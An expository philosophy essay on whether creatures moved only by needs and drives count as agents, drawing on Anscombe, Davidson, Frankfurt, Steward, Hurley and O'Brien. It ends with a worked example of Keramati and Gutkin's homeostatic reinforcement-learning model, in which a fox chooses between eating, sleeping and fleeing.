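# Acting from need and acting on a decision: whether a creature can act without intentions

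## Needs, desires, intentions and decisions

The philosophy of action studies the difference between acting and merely undergoing something. Most of it concerns human beings, but one of its oldest problems is how to classify what other animals do. When ants build a nest or a cat stalks a bird, they do something in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, philosophers since at least Plato and Aristotle have distinguished such behaviour from the things people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater. How the two differ depends on what needs, desires, intentions and decisions are, and on which of them a creature must have to count as acting.

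A fox eats when it is hungry, runs when a dog comes near and sleeps when it is tired. A woman has the same needs and acts on them too, but one evening she also decides to build a wooden boat, which she expects to take two years. She rents a shed, orders oak, learns to steam planks and turns down summer work that would have kept her away. Hunger, danger and fatigue don't explain these actions.

### Needs, drives and desires

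A *need* is a condition that a creature must keep within limits to survive or function, such as its energy, safety or rest. A well-fed fox still needs energy in this sense. Psychologists often use the word a little differently. *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* suggests viewing a need as the lack of something necessary, and treats that lack as a threat to homeostasis, the internal balance a body must maintain. It is clearer to use "need" for the standing condition and "unmet need" for an actual lack.

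A *drive* is an internal state, such as hunger, that rises with an unmet need and pushes behaviour towards meeting it. *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* summarises the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-based theory of motivation, in which deprivation produces tension, the tension pushes the creature into activity, and a stronger drive produces greater effort. None of this requires the creature to represent its goal. Falling energy reserves could make the fox restless, and the smell of a vole could then make it pounce, without any state in the fox that stands for a full stomach.

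A drive can also change in strength without any change in what the creature could report. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy faces flashed too briefly to notice. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than after neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. These effects appeared only in people who were already thirsty. The pull towards the drink changed without their noticing, but they presumably knew that they were thirsty, so the result does not establish that a drive can be wholly unfelt.

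A *desire* represents an outcome and motivates the creature to bring it about in light of its beliefs. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's contrast between drives and preferences. Drives signal departures from homeostasis, and a built-in ranking can determine which drive the creature acts on. Preferences, which are roughly what we call desires here, represent goal states and allow a creature to reason from ends to means. So a change of belief should change what a desire motivates the creature to do. If the boat-builder learns that her oak is rotten, she looks for other timber, because she wants a sound boat and now believes that this oak will not give her one.

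*The benefits of rule following* distinguishes organisms that consult explicit states about what they ought to do from organisms that react by behavioural reflexes. This distinction is hard to apply because an observer sees only the behaviour. Sterelny has argued that an explanation by drives sometimes works as well as a plausible explanation by desires. Everyday talk of wanting doesn't help, because it covers both. Anscombe (1957) wrote in *Intention* that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and on the simplest theories of desire, which are the most widely held according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire tea is to be disposed to get oneself some tea. By that standard, a fox digging at a vole's burrow wants the vole, whether it is consulting an explicit state or reacting by reflex.

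The fox in the example is a *drive-driven creature*, one whose behaviour depends only on the current strength of its drives and on what it perceives. Real foxes may well be more complicated. The boat-builder has drives too, but they poorly explain why she builds her boat, much as Hull's theory poorly explains why people climb mountains. Hull did allow for learned drives, such as a drive to earn money, and a defender could add a learned drive for boats. That would keep the word "drive", but a drive is supposed to rise with an unmet need, and it is hard to name such a need for boats.

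### Intentions, decisions and projects

The boat-builder had wanted a boat for years before that evening in March. She also wanted to spend the same savings on travel, and there was nothing wrong with wanting both. An *intention* is a state of being settled on doing something, which guides action and limits further deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action illustrates the difference between wanting and intending with a trip to the dentist. Someone may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, and still not go until they intend to.

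A *decision* is the act of forming an intention when one has not yet settled what to do. In the afternoon the boat-builder was still wondering whether to build or to travel, and by bedtime she had decided to build. The decision was over that evening, but the intention has to last two years. People report the act of deciding and the state of intending in nearly the same words ("I've decided to", "I'm going to").

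Anscombe opened her book by distinguishing three forms of intention, and the boat-builder has all three. In April she intends to launch the boat in the second summer, which is an intention for the future. In May she saws a plank with the intention of making a keel. She also saws it intentionally, not by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009), the main task of the philosophy of intention is to explain what unites these forms. Most philosophers now start from intending as a state of mind, as the definition above does, and explain the other two forms in terms of it. A minority, drawing on Anscombe, hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it.

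An *imposed task* is something a creature does because a present need requires it. Everything the fox in the example does is an imposed task, and so is the boat-builder's lunch. A *decided project* is an extended undertaking that an agent takes on by decision and pursues through further plans. An activity can be long without being a decided project. Ants may spend a long time on a nest, for example, but we need not suppose that they decided to build it. A decided project can also serve a bodily need. If the boat-builder digs a well in May because she expects the stream to dry up in August, the well is for a thirst she does not yet have, and the digging is a project if she took it on by decision. When she lights the stove in her shed because she is cold, she is doing an imposed task in the middle of a project.

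Needs, hunger, desires and intentions begin and end at different times. Her needs last as long as she does. Her hunger rises towards noon and is gone by one. Her desire for a boat began in childhood and might well survive if she ran out of money and gave up building. Her intention starts with the decision in March and lasts until she launches the boat or drops the plan. At night, when she is asleep because she is tired and is doing nothing about the boat, she still intends to finish it. An agent that forms intentions about the future and uses them to organise its later thought and action, for example by turning down the summer work, is a *planning agent*.

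### Intention and intentionality

*Intentionality* is often confused with intention. Philosophers use the term for a state's being about something. The boat-builder's belief that the oak is dry is about the oak, and her hope for a calm launch day is about the weather, so both states have intentionality. Neither is an intention (she can hope for calm weather, but she cannot intend it). Every intention has intentionality, because it is about what the agent is to do, but so do many states that are not intentions.

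The literature also mixes these words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, "the intentionality of intentional actions" means that the agent does them on purpose. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) uses the noun for a logical peculiarity of sentences about what people intend. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, who is Polonius, but it does not follow that Hamlet intentionally kills Polonius. It is safer to use "about" for aboutness and keep "intentional" for what an agent does on purpose. Even if the fox's hunger turned out to be about voles, to say that the fox intends to catch one would be a further claim.

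### The standard conception of action

Anscombe's book and Davidson's essays are the source of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception of action. On this view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description, and acting intentionally means acting for a reason.

Davidson counts an event as a person's action if it is intentional under some description, and the same event can have several true descriptions. When the boat-builder saws her plank and the noise wakes a neighbour's baby, she moves her arm, saws a plank, starts on a keel and wakes the baby, all in one event. She does it intentionally under the first three descriptions but not under the last. Waking the baby is still something she did, because it is the same event as the sawing, which was intentional. In Davidson's example, someone who empties a cup on purpose, thinking it holds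 tea, does not spill coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still their action because they meant to empty the cup. If somebody else jogs their hand, the spilling is not intentional under any description, so it is not their action.

Anscombe linked intentional action to reasons by identifying intentional actions as those about which one can ask "Why?" to learn the agent's reason. "To make a keel" is an answer to that question. If the agent instead says "I didn't know I was doing that", the question doesn't apply, and the action was not intentional under that description. Anscombe thought the question still applies when the agent says "for no particular reason", just as "none" properly answers the question of how much money is in your pocket. O'Brien disagrees in *Actions and questions*, arguing that a person who idly but intentionally drums their fingers and says "no reason" is correcting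 the question, not answering it.

Davidson held that a reason consists of a *pro attitude*, which is a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The boat-builder favours whatever gets her a keel, and she believes that sawing this plank will help. Pro attitudes include much more than desires in the sense defined above. Davidson also counts moral views, economic prejudices, urges, and a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. An urge may be no more than a drive, so the fox might have a pro attitude towards getting food. It might still lack a reason to pounce, because it would also need something like a belief that pouncing is a way of getting food.

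Davidson also claimed that the reason for which someone acts causes the action, but the standard conception does not depend on this claim. Suppose the boat-builder has two reasons for going to the timber yard: she needs oak, and an old friend works there. She goes, but only for the oak. Both reasons would make sense of the trip, but according to Davidson the first is the reason she went because it caused her to go. Philosophers call the resulting account the standard theory, or the causal theory, of action. Anscombe, who is as much a source of the standard conception as Davidson is, denied that the relation between an intention and its execution is causal. An objection to the causal theory may therefore not apply to the standard conception.

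### Three questions

Whether a creature like the fox acts is really three questions, and writers often run them together.

One question is whether action requires intention. On the standard conception, every action is intentional under some description, but this may not settle the question, because acting intentionally and having an intention may not be the same thing. According to Ferrero's *Intention*, Davidson first denied that intentions exist as separate states, holding that a suitable attitude and belief were enough for intentional action, but reversed that view in 1978. Philosophers also disagree about which animals can have intentions. Aucouturier (2021) notes that Anscombe allowed that animals can have intentions although they cannot express them, whereas Davidson thought that attitudes such as belief require language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further option,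 which is to recognise a level of purposeful activity below intentional action, with a spider as the example.

An intention may not require a decision. The boat-builder made a decision on a particular evening, but Davidson begins his essay on intending with someone who intends to build a squirrel house without having decided to or reasoned about it. He adds that people can come to have an intention so gradually that they could not say when it happened. Another boat-builder might buy some plans because they were cheap, then a few planks, then a steam box, and notice one morning that they already intend to build a boat.

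The last question is whether a decision requires ends of one's own. A shipwright working for wages decides how to lay the keel and in what order to fit the planks, though a customer chose the boat. A starving man at a fork in the path decides between the river and the woods, though his goal of finding food comes from hunger. Even the original boat-builder never decided to be fond of boats. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them. Someone might require that kind of caring before an end counts as a person's own, or even before a choice counts as a decision.

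People understandably run the three questions together, because answering yes to all of them gives a single argument. If every action requires an intention, every intention requires a decision, and every decision requires ends of one's own, then a creature whose only ends come from its needs never acts. Rejecting any one of these premises stops the argument, but the conclusion that follows depends on which one is rejected. If actions don't require intentions, the fox may act without intending anything. If intentions don't require decisions, it may intend to catch the vole without having decided to. If decisions don't require ends of one's own, a creature that pursues only food, safety and sleep might still decide how to get them.

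## Whether a creature can act without intending anything

Nobody who watched the fox dig at a vole's burrow would doubt that it was doing something. On the standard conception of action, however, the fox acts only if it does something intentionally, and Davidson thought that a creature without language could not. His argument has three premises:

1. A creature acts only if it can have intentions.
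2. It can have intentions only if it can have propositional thoughts, such as the belief that there is a vole in the burrow.
3. It can have propositional thoughts only if it has a language.

Foxes have no language, so if the premises are true, no fox has ever acted. Davidson seems never to have stated this conclusion explicitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that animals cannot act intentionally, and his definition of action commits him to the further claim that they cannot act at all.

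Few philosophers accept the conclusion today, and the encyclopedia calls scepticism about animal action "moribund". But those who reject the conclusion disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Denying that action requires intention leads to a very different idea of an agent from denying that intention requires language.

### Davidson's argument from language

The suspicion that animals don't fully act is much older than Davidson. Aristotle allowed that animals do things voluntarily but reserved action proper (*praxis*) for mature human beings, because only they deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ralf Stoecker as a modern defender of a similar view. Stoecker argued in 2009 that an agent must be able to act on arguments, meaning grounds on which one might reasonably act.

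Davidson held that acting intentionally requires a reason, and that a reason includes a belief. On his account, a fox that cannot believe anything therefore does nothing intentionally. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he proposed *propositional attitudes* as the test of whether a creature is rational. These are states such as beliefs, hopes and intentions, whose content we can give with a clause like "that there is a vole in the burrow".

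One reason to think that belief needs language is that it is hard to say exactly what an animal without language believes. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, repeats an example from Stephen Stich, in which we want to say that a dog believes the cat is up the tree. It isn't obvious that the dog distinguishes cats from squirrels and the other small animals it likes to chase, or trees from bushes. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow, and the teaching page *Donald Davidson* suggests reading Davidson's paper as an explanation and defence of that remark. Taken alone, this argument is weak, because a dog could have thoughts that our words don't fit.

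Davidson's main argument was that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief. Suppose someone believes that there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson thought that this kind of surprise involves noticing that one's belief was false, and so requires the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false regardless of what one thinks. He thought that we get this idea by talking to others about a world we share with them. Ludwig (2011) summarises the result in *Triangulation Triangulated* as the claim that a creature has propositional attitudes if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers. Davidson could think of no source of the idea of objective truth other than language, but he admitted that he could not show there was none.

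A creature probably doesn't need the idea to correct a mistake, either. If the fox pounces where it heard a vole and lands on bare grass, it starts listening again. It appears to have changed its view of where the vole is, and it could have done so without thinking about its views. Davidson would have to say that only its behaviour changed.

The argument also applies to human infants. In his summary of the paper, reproduced on PhilArchive, Davidson says that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is rational, although the infant will probably become so. Several philosophers have objected that if infants have no agency at all, it is mysterious how they become agents. This objection gives some reason to doubt Davidson's view but doesn't refute it, because children also learn to speak without having spoken before.

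### Acting without intentions

Harry Frankfurt's counterexample, from 1978, is a spider walking across the ground. Its legs could move in exactly the same way if a child tied strings to them and worked the spider like a puppet, but then the spider wouldn't be the one moving them. This looks like the difference between raising your arm and having somebody else lift it. Steward points out that we can draw this distinction without having an opinion about whether spiders have beliefs or intentions.

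The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* set out Frankfurt's reasoning. Spiders' lives contain the same contrast between actions and mere happenings as ours. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention can't explain the contrast in their case. Since the contrast is the same in ours, Frankfurt concluded that intention isn't what makes human behaviour action either. This conclusion is stronger than the example of the fox requires.

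*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions, and refers to research on spider cognition. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward describes a hunt that Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson saw in an Australian rainforest. A jumping spider called *Portia*, which eats other spiders, tried several ways of luring one out of the centre of its web, and failed. It then disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat its prey. Steward takes this to suggest that *Portia* kept up an intention while it could not continuously see its prey.

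If so, spiders are a bad example of agents without intentions, but they are still a problem for Davidson, who holds that action requires intention and that intention requires language. Since spiders don't talk, he can keep both claims only by denying that a walking spider is acting. If it is acting, then either it has no intentions and the first claim is false, or it has intentions and the second is false.

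A walking spider differs from a puppet because the cause of its movement is inside it. A defender of Davidson could reply that this doesn't make its walking an action, since the cause of a heartbeat is also inside the body and a heartbeat isn't an action. Frankfurt's answer was that an action is behaviour that an agent guides. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the person guides it, not the person. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill who likes the car's speed and direction may touch nothing, but still guides the car because they would steer or brake if they had to.

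Even people who think that action requires intention need something like guidance in their account of it. In one of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and belief would normally explain why he let go. Here they unnerve him so much that his hold loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. He seems to lack control over the movement as it happens, and a spider crossing uneven ground may well have that kind of control.

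But it is hard to say what makes guidance the creature's own. The spider's nervous system adjusts its legs much as ours adjusts our pupils, so it is unclear why the spider counts as guiding its legs when we don't count as guiding our pupils. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in the versions of Frankfurt's theory that later philosophers developed to cover passive, automatic and habitual actions. It recommends keeping a different claim of Frankfurt's, that actions and mere movements are inherently different, and draws on Anscombe to explain the difference.

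Frankfurt's critics can dispute what spiders are like, but *sub-intentional acts* raise the same problem in people. Brian O'Shaughnessy introduced the term for acts such as the idle tongue movements people make while thinking about something else. Steward's examples are absent-mindedly scratching an itch and fiddling with one's jewellery. Suppose the boat-builder runs her tongue along her teeth as she studies a plan. If someone asks her why, she will say she hadn't noticed. By Anscombe's test she was not doing it intentionally, and it is hard to find any other description under which she was. Steward thinks such movements are still actions because they are due to the agent, even if she neither intends nor wants them.

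Habits make a weaker case against the standard conception than the boat-builder's tongue movements do. People steer and change gear without thinking about it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the standard theory reply that such movements usually serve a longer-term intention, such as an intention to drive home. The boat-builder's tongue movements serve no such intention. She can also stop them as soon as someone mentions them, which she can't do with hiccups. A theory of action ought to address this difference, even if it classes the tongue movements with hiccups rather than with actions.

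John Hyman explains action without mentioning intention, the will or a power to choose. According to Bianchi's *On Action and Integration*, Hyman holds that an action is the causing of a change by a substance, meaning a persisting thing or stuff. He also holds that a human action, as opposed to something that a part of a human being does, results from the integrated operation of the person's cognitive and motor systems. Bianchi criticizes the second claim. The first seems to imply, surprisingly, that water is an agent when it rusts a gate.

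Steward uses the word "agent" more strictly, only for things with a *two-way power*, which is a power to do something or not to do it. The medieval philosopher Duns Scotus distinguished such powers from one-way powers. Copper sulphate, for example, has a one-way power to dissolve in water, since in the right conditions it can't do anything else. Similarly, rust is inevitable when iron, oxygen and water are together. Steward writes in The Philosophers' Magazine that we can say the oxygen and water act on the iron, but we could equally well say that the iron acts on them.

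An animal with a two-way power *settles* some of what its body does. When a cow wanders across a field, its movements need not have happened exactly how or when they did, even given everything that had happened before. Instinct limits what an animal can settle. As Steward puts it, cows are not free to decide not to graze. But often instinct fixes a goal and the animal settles where, when and how to pursue it. A spider, for example, might be able to decide which of two places is better for a web.

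On this account, if prior conditions determine everything that happens, then nothing ever settles anything in Steward's sense, and neither people nor cows act. Steward accepts that the account requires some results to be neither determined nor a matter of chance, and it is hard to say what such a result would be. The account also leaves it unclear whether a creature driven only by its needs can act. If the present strength of the fox's drives, together with what it perceives, fixes every movement it makes, the fox settles nothing and is not an agent. If its hunger only sends it hunting and leaves the route open, it may be an agent.

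Someone who finds settling too mysterious could adapt an idea of Daniel Dennett's and count as an agent anything whose behaviour we predict better by considering its goals and information. Dennett pointed out that one could treat even a lectern this way, by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will do nothing, but we knew that already, whereas considering a cow's goals and information helps us predict what it will do. On this view agency comes in degrees and probably extends to chess computers.

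In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed *minimal agency*, the least demanding account of agency that still requires a living thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a minimal agent as a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. It regulates its interactions with its environment and maintains itself by its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that bacteria qualify. A bacterium that swims towards sugar, for example, would have the goal of continuing to exist, although nothing in it represents that goal. Artificial systems do not qualify because they do not maintain themselves by metabolism.

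Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an organism is an agent partly because it has needs, since a thing with nothing to maintain would have no goal of its own. This reverses the usual worry that a creature moved only by its needs might not be an agent.

These accounts differ about the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims with tiny hairs. Which way it moves depends on a fairly small number of factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. Steward would not be surprised if such factors almost entirely determined its movements, in which case it would have nothing left to settle and would not be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably count it as an agent, since it is no simpler than a bacterium. It is less clear whether it would be an agent on Dennett's approach, because if we can already predict where it will go from temperature and acidity, ascribing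 goals to it may add little.

### Intending without speaking

A philosopher who wants to keep the link between action and intention can instead accept that animals have intentions. Anscombe does this in section 47 of *Intention*, where she describes a cat that crouches and slinks along with its eye fixed on a bird. If someone asks why the cat is crouching, we say that it is stalking the bird. This answer describes a further thing the cat is doing in crouching, and we describe people's intentions in the same way. Such descriptions are not enough by themselves to show intention, because we can describe any event by its effects. Anscombe also points to the cat's perception of the bird and to what the cat does if it catches the bird.

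Steward's conditions give a mixed result for a bird building its first nest. She asks whether such a bird has any idea why it is building. It can see the moss it is weaving and the nest taking shape, so there is some basis for saying that it weaves in order to build. There is much less basis for saying that it builds in order to raise chicks, since it has never bred before.

Davidson could accept that we talk about cats as Anscombe says and deny that the talk is literally true. Hans-Johann Glock has given a reason for taking it literally. He holds that reasons are conditions in the world, and that acting for a reason does not require the ability to reflect on it. When a dog comes near a fox, the fox's reason for running is that the dog is coming. The fox has to notice the dog, but it need not ask itself whether an approaching dog is a good reason to run, so it needs no concept of reason or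 belief. Mistakes are harder to explain on this view. If the fox runs from a log it mistook for a dog, there is no dog to be its reason, and we seem to need something like a belief to explain why it ran, though this need not be a belief about beliefs.

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley considers how much structure a creature's thought must have before it can act for reasons of its own, starting with a case that has too little. An animal that has learned to expect food in a certain place salivates there, but not in order to get the food, since it would salivate even if doing so kept the food from coming. Intentional agency requires that means and ends can vary independently. The same end leads to different behaviour when the creature perceives different means to it, and the same behaviour can serve different ends. For example, a cat that stops creeping through a hedge when it finds a gap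 in the fence has kept its end and changed its means.

Hurley doesn't think that having reasons requires the ability to apply a concept to every subject. Suppose a monkey has seen that A dominates B and that B dominates C, and works out that A dominates C. It may use this knowledge sensibly for many social purposes and still be unable to work out, in the same way, which of three trees has the most fruit. Hurley offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim that any actual monkey is like this. Such an animal would have reasons, but only within limited areas, which Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality".

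Thermostats also vary their output to reach a target, but Hurley does not want to say that they act for reasons. The proposed difference is that an agent can make mistakes. If a thermostat lets a room go cold, nothing in its dispositions settles whether it was regulating to 20 degrees badly or to 15 degrees well. An animal has more complex and flexible forms of control, and evolution has given its behaviour functions that it can fail to carry out. Hurley thinks that together these allow an animal to make mistakes, but admits to having no conclusive argument. Perhaps the best reply to a sceptic is that it is just as hard to say what makes it true that a person is following one rule badly rather than another rule well, and that having language does not obviously make this easier.

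This undermines one of Davidson's premises, but which one depends partly on what we call a propositional thought. If a thought counts as propositional only when the thinker can separate its parts and reuse them in thoughts about any topic, then an animal can have intentions without propositional thoughts. If rougher thoughts count too, an animal can have propositional thoughts without language. Hurley makes a similar point about the phrase "conceptual abilities" and does not much mind which usage we adopt.

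### The arrow and the archer

About seven hundred years before Davidson's paper, Thomas Aquinas considered the same question in his *Summa Theologiae* and concluded that animals intend things in one sense but not in another. In the English text, CCEL's *Whether intention is within the competency of irrational animals?*, to intend is to tend towards something, which both a mover and the thing it moves can do. An arrow tends towards the target because the archer shot it there, and animals intend their ends in the same way because natural instinct moves them. Intending in the proper sense is directing a movement, one's own or another's, towards an end, and Aquinas thought that only reason can do this.

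An obvious objection is that animals do act for ends, as when they look for food. Aquinas replied that instinct makes an animal desire the end and move toward it, but the animal does not think that it can gain the end by moving.

Aquinas's arrow is not a very good model for a cat hunting a bird. An arrow wants nothing, whereas Aquinas says that animals desire their ends, and it doesn't change course when its target moves, as the cat does. Aquinas could answer that instinct also explains the changes of course. The dispute is then over whether adjusting one's means to an end involves any thought that those means lead to it. Hurley would say that it involves at least a practical grasp of the connection.

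Even if the cat does direct itself to the bird, Aquinas might still be partly right, because the cat did not give itself an interest in birds. An agent can direct its own movements towards an end that something else has set for it, as the boat-builder does whenever she walks up to the house for lunch.

### The cat and the child

An account that includes bacteria may not tell us much. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) makes this complaint about a narrower category, creatures whose purposeful behaviour is guided by states that are about something. This category might well include a bee that registers nectar and flies to it, and it would also include adults who plan for the future, learn skills and judge some of their options to be imprudent or wrong. O'Brien argues that few interesting generalisations would hold across such different members, and that we would have to divide the category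 before we could use it.

This doesn't rule out that bees or bacteria act, and it doesn't show that philosophers should study only the sophisticated cases. Pacherie notes that those who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary agency. A wide notion of acting is useful at least for distinguishing the walking spider from the spider on strings. But we can know that a creature acts in this sense without knowing whether it has reasons or plans, or could deserve blame.

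O'Brien's own list of requirements is longer. An intentional agent must be able to adapt when something obstructs it, which the Sphex wasp notoriously fails to do, and to revise its information rationally. It must also have desires, or something like them, and some independence from the ones that nature or a designer gave it. The bee probably doesn't meet these requirements. O'Brien then compares a cat with a child to see whether the list needs more.

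The cat is hungry, sees a pigeon and begins to stalk it. When it notices a large dog approaching the pigeon, it gives up, retreats to lie in the sun, and watches for the dog to leave. O'Brien stipulates that the cat does not judge the pursuit to be a mistake and cannot see that it has more than one option. The pigeon looks desirable and the dog looks threatening, and these impressions lead directly to its actions.

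The child is hungry too, and reaches for an apple. Her friend frowns and begins to protest. She hesitates because she thinks the apple belongs to her friend and it would be wrong to take it, not merely because she has learned to stop when people frown. After more thought, she decides to leave it.

Requiring an intentional agent to recognise reasons as reasons, or to decide between courses of action that seem open to it, would exclude the cat. O'Brien tentatively prefers to use these conditions to distinguish kinds of intentional agent. On this view, the cat and the child are both intentional agents, but only the child is the kind that decides.

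The proposed condition requires only the *capacity* to decide, so it isn't refuted just because people do a great deal intentionally without deciding to. An adult who absent-mindedly eats a biscuit has that capacity, whether or not he used it then.

A better argument is based on how the two stories begin. Before her friend frowns, the child reaches for the apple because she is hungry and it looks delicious. The cat sets off after the pigeon for much the same kind of reason. If the child's reaching is already an exercise of intentional agency without involving her capacity to decide, the cat's lack of that capacity is an odd reason to deny that its stalking is one too.

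Matthew Boyle's reading of Aristotle, which Steward finds convincing, offers a reply to this. On this reading, rationality transforms an animal's whole life rather than just adding a power to it, somewhat as being an animal transforms the functions that animals share with plants. The child's reaching would then differ in kind from the cat's stalking even before the child thinks about it, perhaps because someone can ask her to justify it. This may be right about rational agents, but it would take a further argument to show that only they act intentionally. So the power to decide looks more like the mark of one kind of intentional agency than of all of it.

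O'Brien suggests that the cat and the child share a first-person perspective. There is something it is like to be each of them, and how things look and feel to them helps produce and guide what they do. Adults deliberate in far more complicated ways, but their deliberation often starts when something strikes them as delicious or disgusting. This could also be why we understand the cat's retreat so easily, since we know what it is like to find something threatening.

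O'Brien cautiously suggests that being an intentional agent depends partly on having experiences, but grants that there may be artificial agents, or imaginary creatures without any experience, that still seem to be intentional agents. Hurley sets consciousness aside, on the ground that even a person can act for a reason without being conscious of it. On Hurley's account, an agent could therefore be as flexible as a cat and feel nothing. If O'Brien is right, whether a fox is an intentional agent depends partly on whether its hunger feels like anything to it, which is hard to learn by watching it dig.

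## How a creature moved only by its needs selects what to do

We can fairly easily describe how hunger could move a fox without knowing whether its hunger feels like anything. The fox's body has *regulated variables*, such as its energy reserves and its temperature. Each variable has a *set point*, the ideal value for the body, and the gap between the actual value and the set point is a *deficit*. The simplest rule for turning deficits into behaviour is to do whatever reduces the largest one, so a fox that is 6 units short of food and 3 units short of rest goes hunting.

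Nothing in this mechanism represents a goal or a plan. It does require that deficits of different kinds be comparable, as if evolution had fixed how many missing calories matter as much as an hour of lost sleep.

### Reward as a fall in total drive

The simplest rule sends the fox off to eat but doesn't tell it how to catch a vole. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, fill this gap with *reinforcement learning*, a theory of how agents learn from rewards which acts to repeat. Such theories usually take the rewards as given, whereas Keramati and Gutkin derive them from the state of the body. They start by combining all the deficits into a total drive:

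$$D(H_t)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^{*}-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the value of the variable $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^{*}$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ are numbers that control how steeply the total drive rises as the deficits grow. If both are 2, the total drive is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the body's state and its set points. (The paper gives 1 as the value for this case, but that makes the total drive a plain sum of the deficits.)

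If an act changes the body's state by $K_t$, its reward is the resulting fall in total drive:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

Suppose the fox is 6 short of food and 3 short of rest, each meal or sleep reduces the relevant deficit by 2, and the fox always does whatever brings the larger reward. With Euclidean distance, its total drive starts at √(36 + 9), or about 6.71. Eating would reduce it to √(16 + 9) = 5, and sleeping only to √(36 + 1), or about 6.08.

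| Food deficit | Rest deficit | Total drive | Reward for eating | Reward for sleeping | What the fox does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6.71 | 1.71 | 0.63 | eats |
| 4 | 3 | 5.00 | 1.39 | 0.88 | eats |
| 2 | 3 | 3.61 | 0.61 | 1.37 | sleeps |

The fox eats twice and then sleeps. With a plain sum of deficits, eating and sleeping would each have brought a reward of 2 every time, so the fox would have had no basis for choosing.

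In this example the fox always acts to reduce its largest deficit, but only because every act reduces a deficit by the same amount. If eating a beetle reduced its hunger by only 0.5 and a long sleep reduced its tiredness from 3 to 0, the fox would sleep first, although its hunger is twice as great.

Euclidean distance simplifies the arithmetic, but Keramati and Gutkin's model matches animal behavior only if $n > m > 1$. Rats work harder for food the hungrier they are, but if a creature's only deficit were hunger, measured by Euclidean distance, it would find every mouthful equally rewarding until it was full.

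In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the agent tries an act, compares the reward with the expected reward, and adjusts the value it gives to that act in that situation. A young fox could learn in the same way, without doing any mathematics, that pouncing is rewarding when it is hungry and hears rustling.

These rewards always add up to the total drive at the start minus the total drive at the end, so going from deficits of 6 and 3 to deficits of 2 and 1 earns 4.47 whatever the order of actions. An agent that maximized only the sum could therefore nearly starve on the way without losing any reward, provided that it recovered. Keramati and Gutkin solve this by *discounting* later rewards, counting them for less than earlier ones. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, eating twice and then sleeping earns 4.07, while sleeping first earns 3.92. They prove that with any such discounting,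 the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, with later deviations discounted too.

### A dog interrupts the meal

Now suppose a dog appears after the fox has eaten once, when its deficits are 4 in food and 3 in rest. Safety, a third variable, suddenly falls 8 short of its set point, and the total drive jumps from 5 to 9.43. If a burst of running reduces the safety deficit by 2, running brings a reward of 1.62, compared with 0.66 for eating and 0.43 for sleeping, so the fox runs.

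The fox is as hungry as before, but the reward for eating has fallen by more than half. Keramati and Gutkin call this the inhibitory effect of irrelevant drives. They cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

If the dog then leaves, the danger falls to zero and the fox eats again because 4 is more than 3. It doesn't need to remember its earlier meal, although an observer might say that it has gone back to it. If the running had raised its rest deficit to 5, it would have gone to sleep instead. When the boat-builder smells smoke, she also drops what she is doing, but afterwards she returns to the same plank because she still intends to make a keel from it.

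### Acting before the need arises

So far the fox has only reacted to deficits it already has. But animals also eat, drink and shiver before they are hungry, thirsty or cold, which is an obvious objection to any theory of this kind. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

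In the simulated version, an agent that warms itself when the signal comes ends up closer to its set point over the following hours than one that does nothing, so it learns to do this. The agent isn't yet cold when it warms itself, so its behavior is explained by earlier deficits, which determined what it learned. A creature moved only by its needs can therefore learn to prepare for a need it doesn't have yet, if something it perceives has regularly come before that need.

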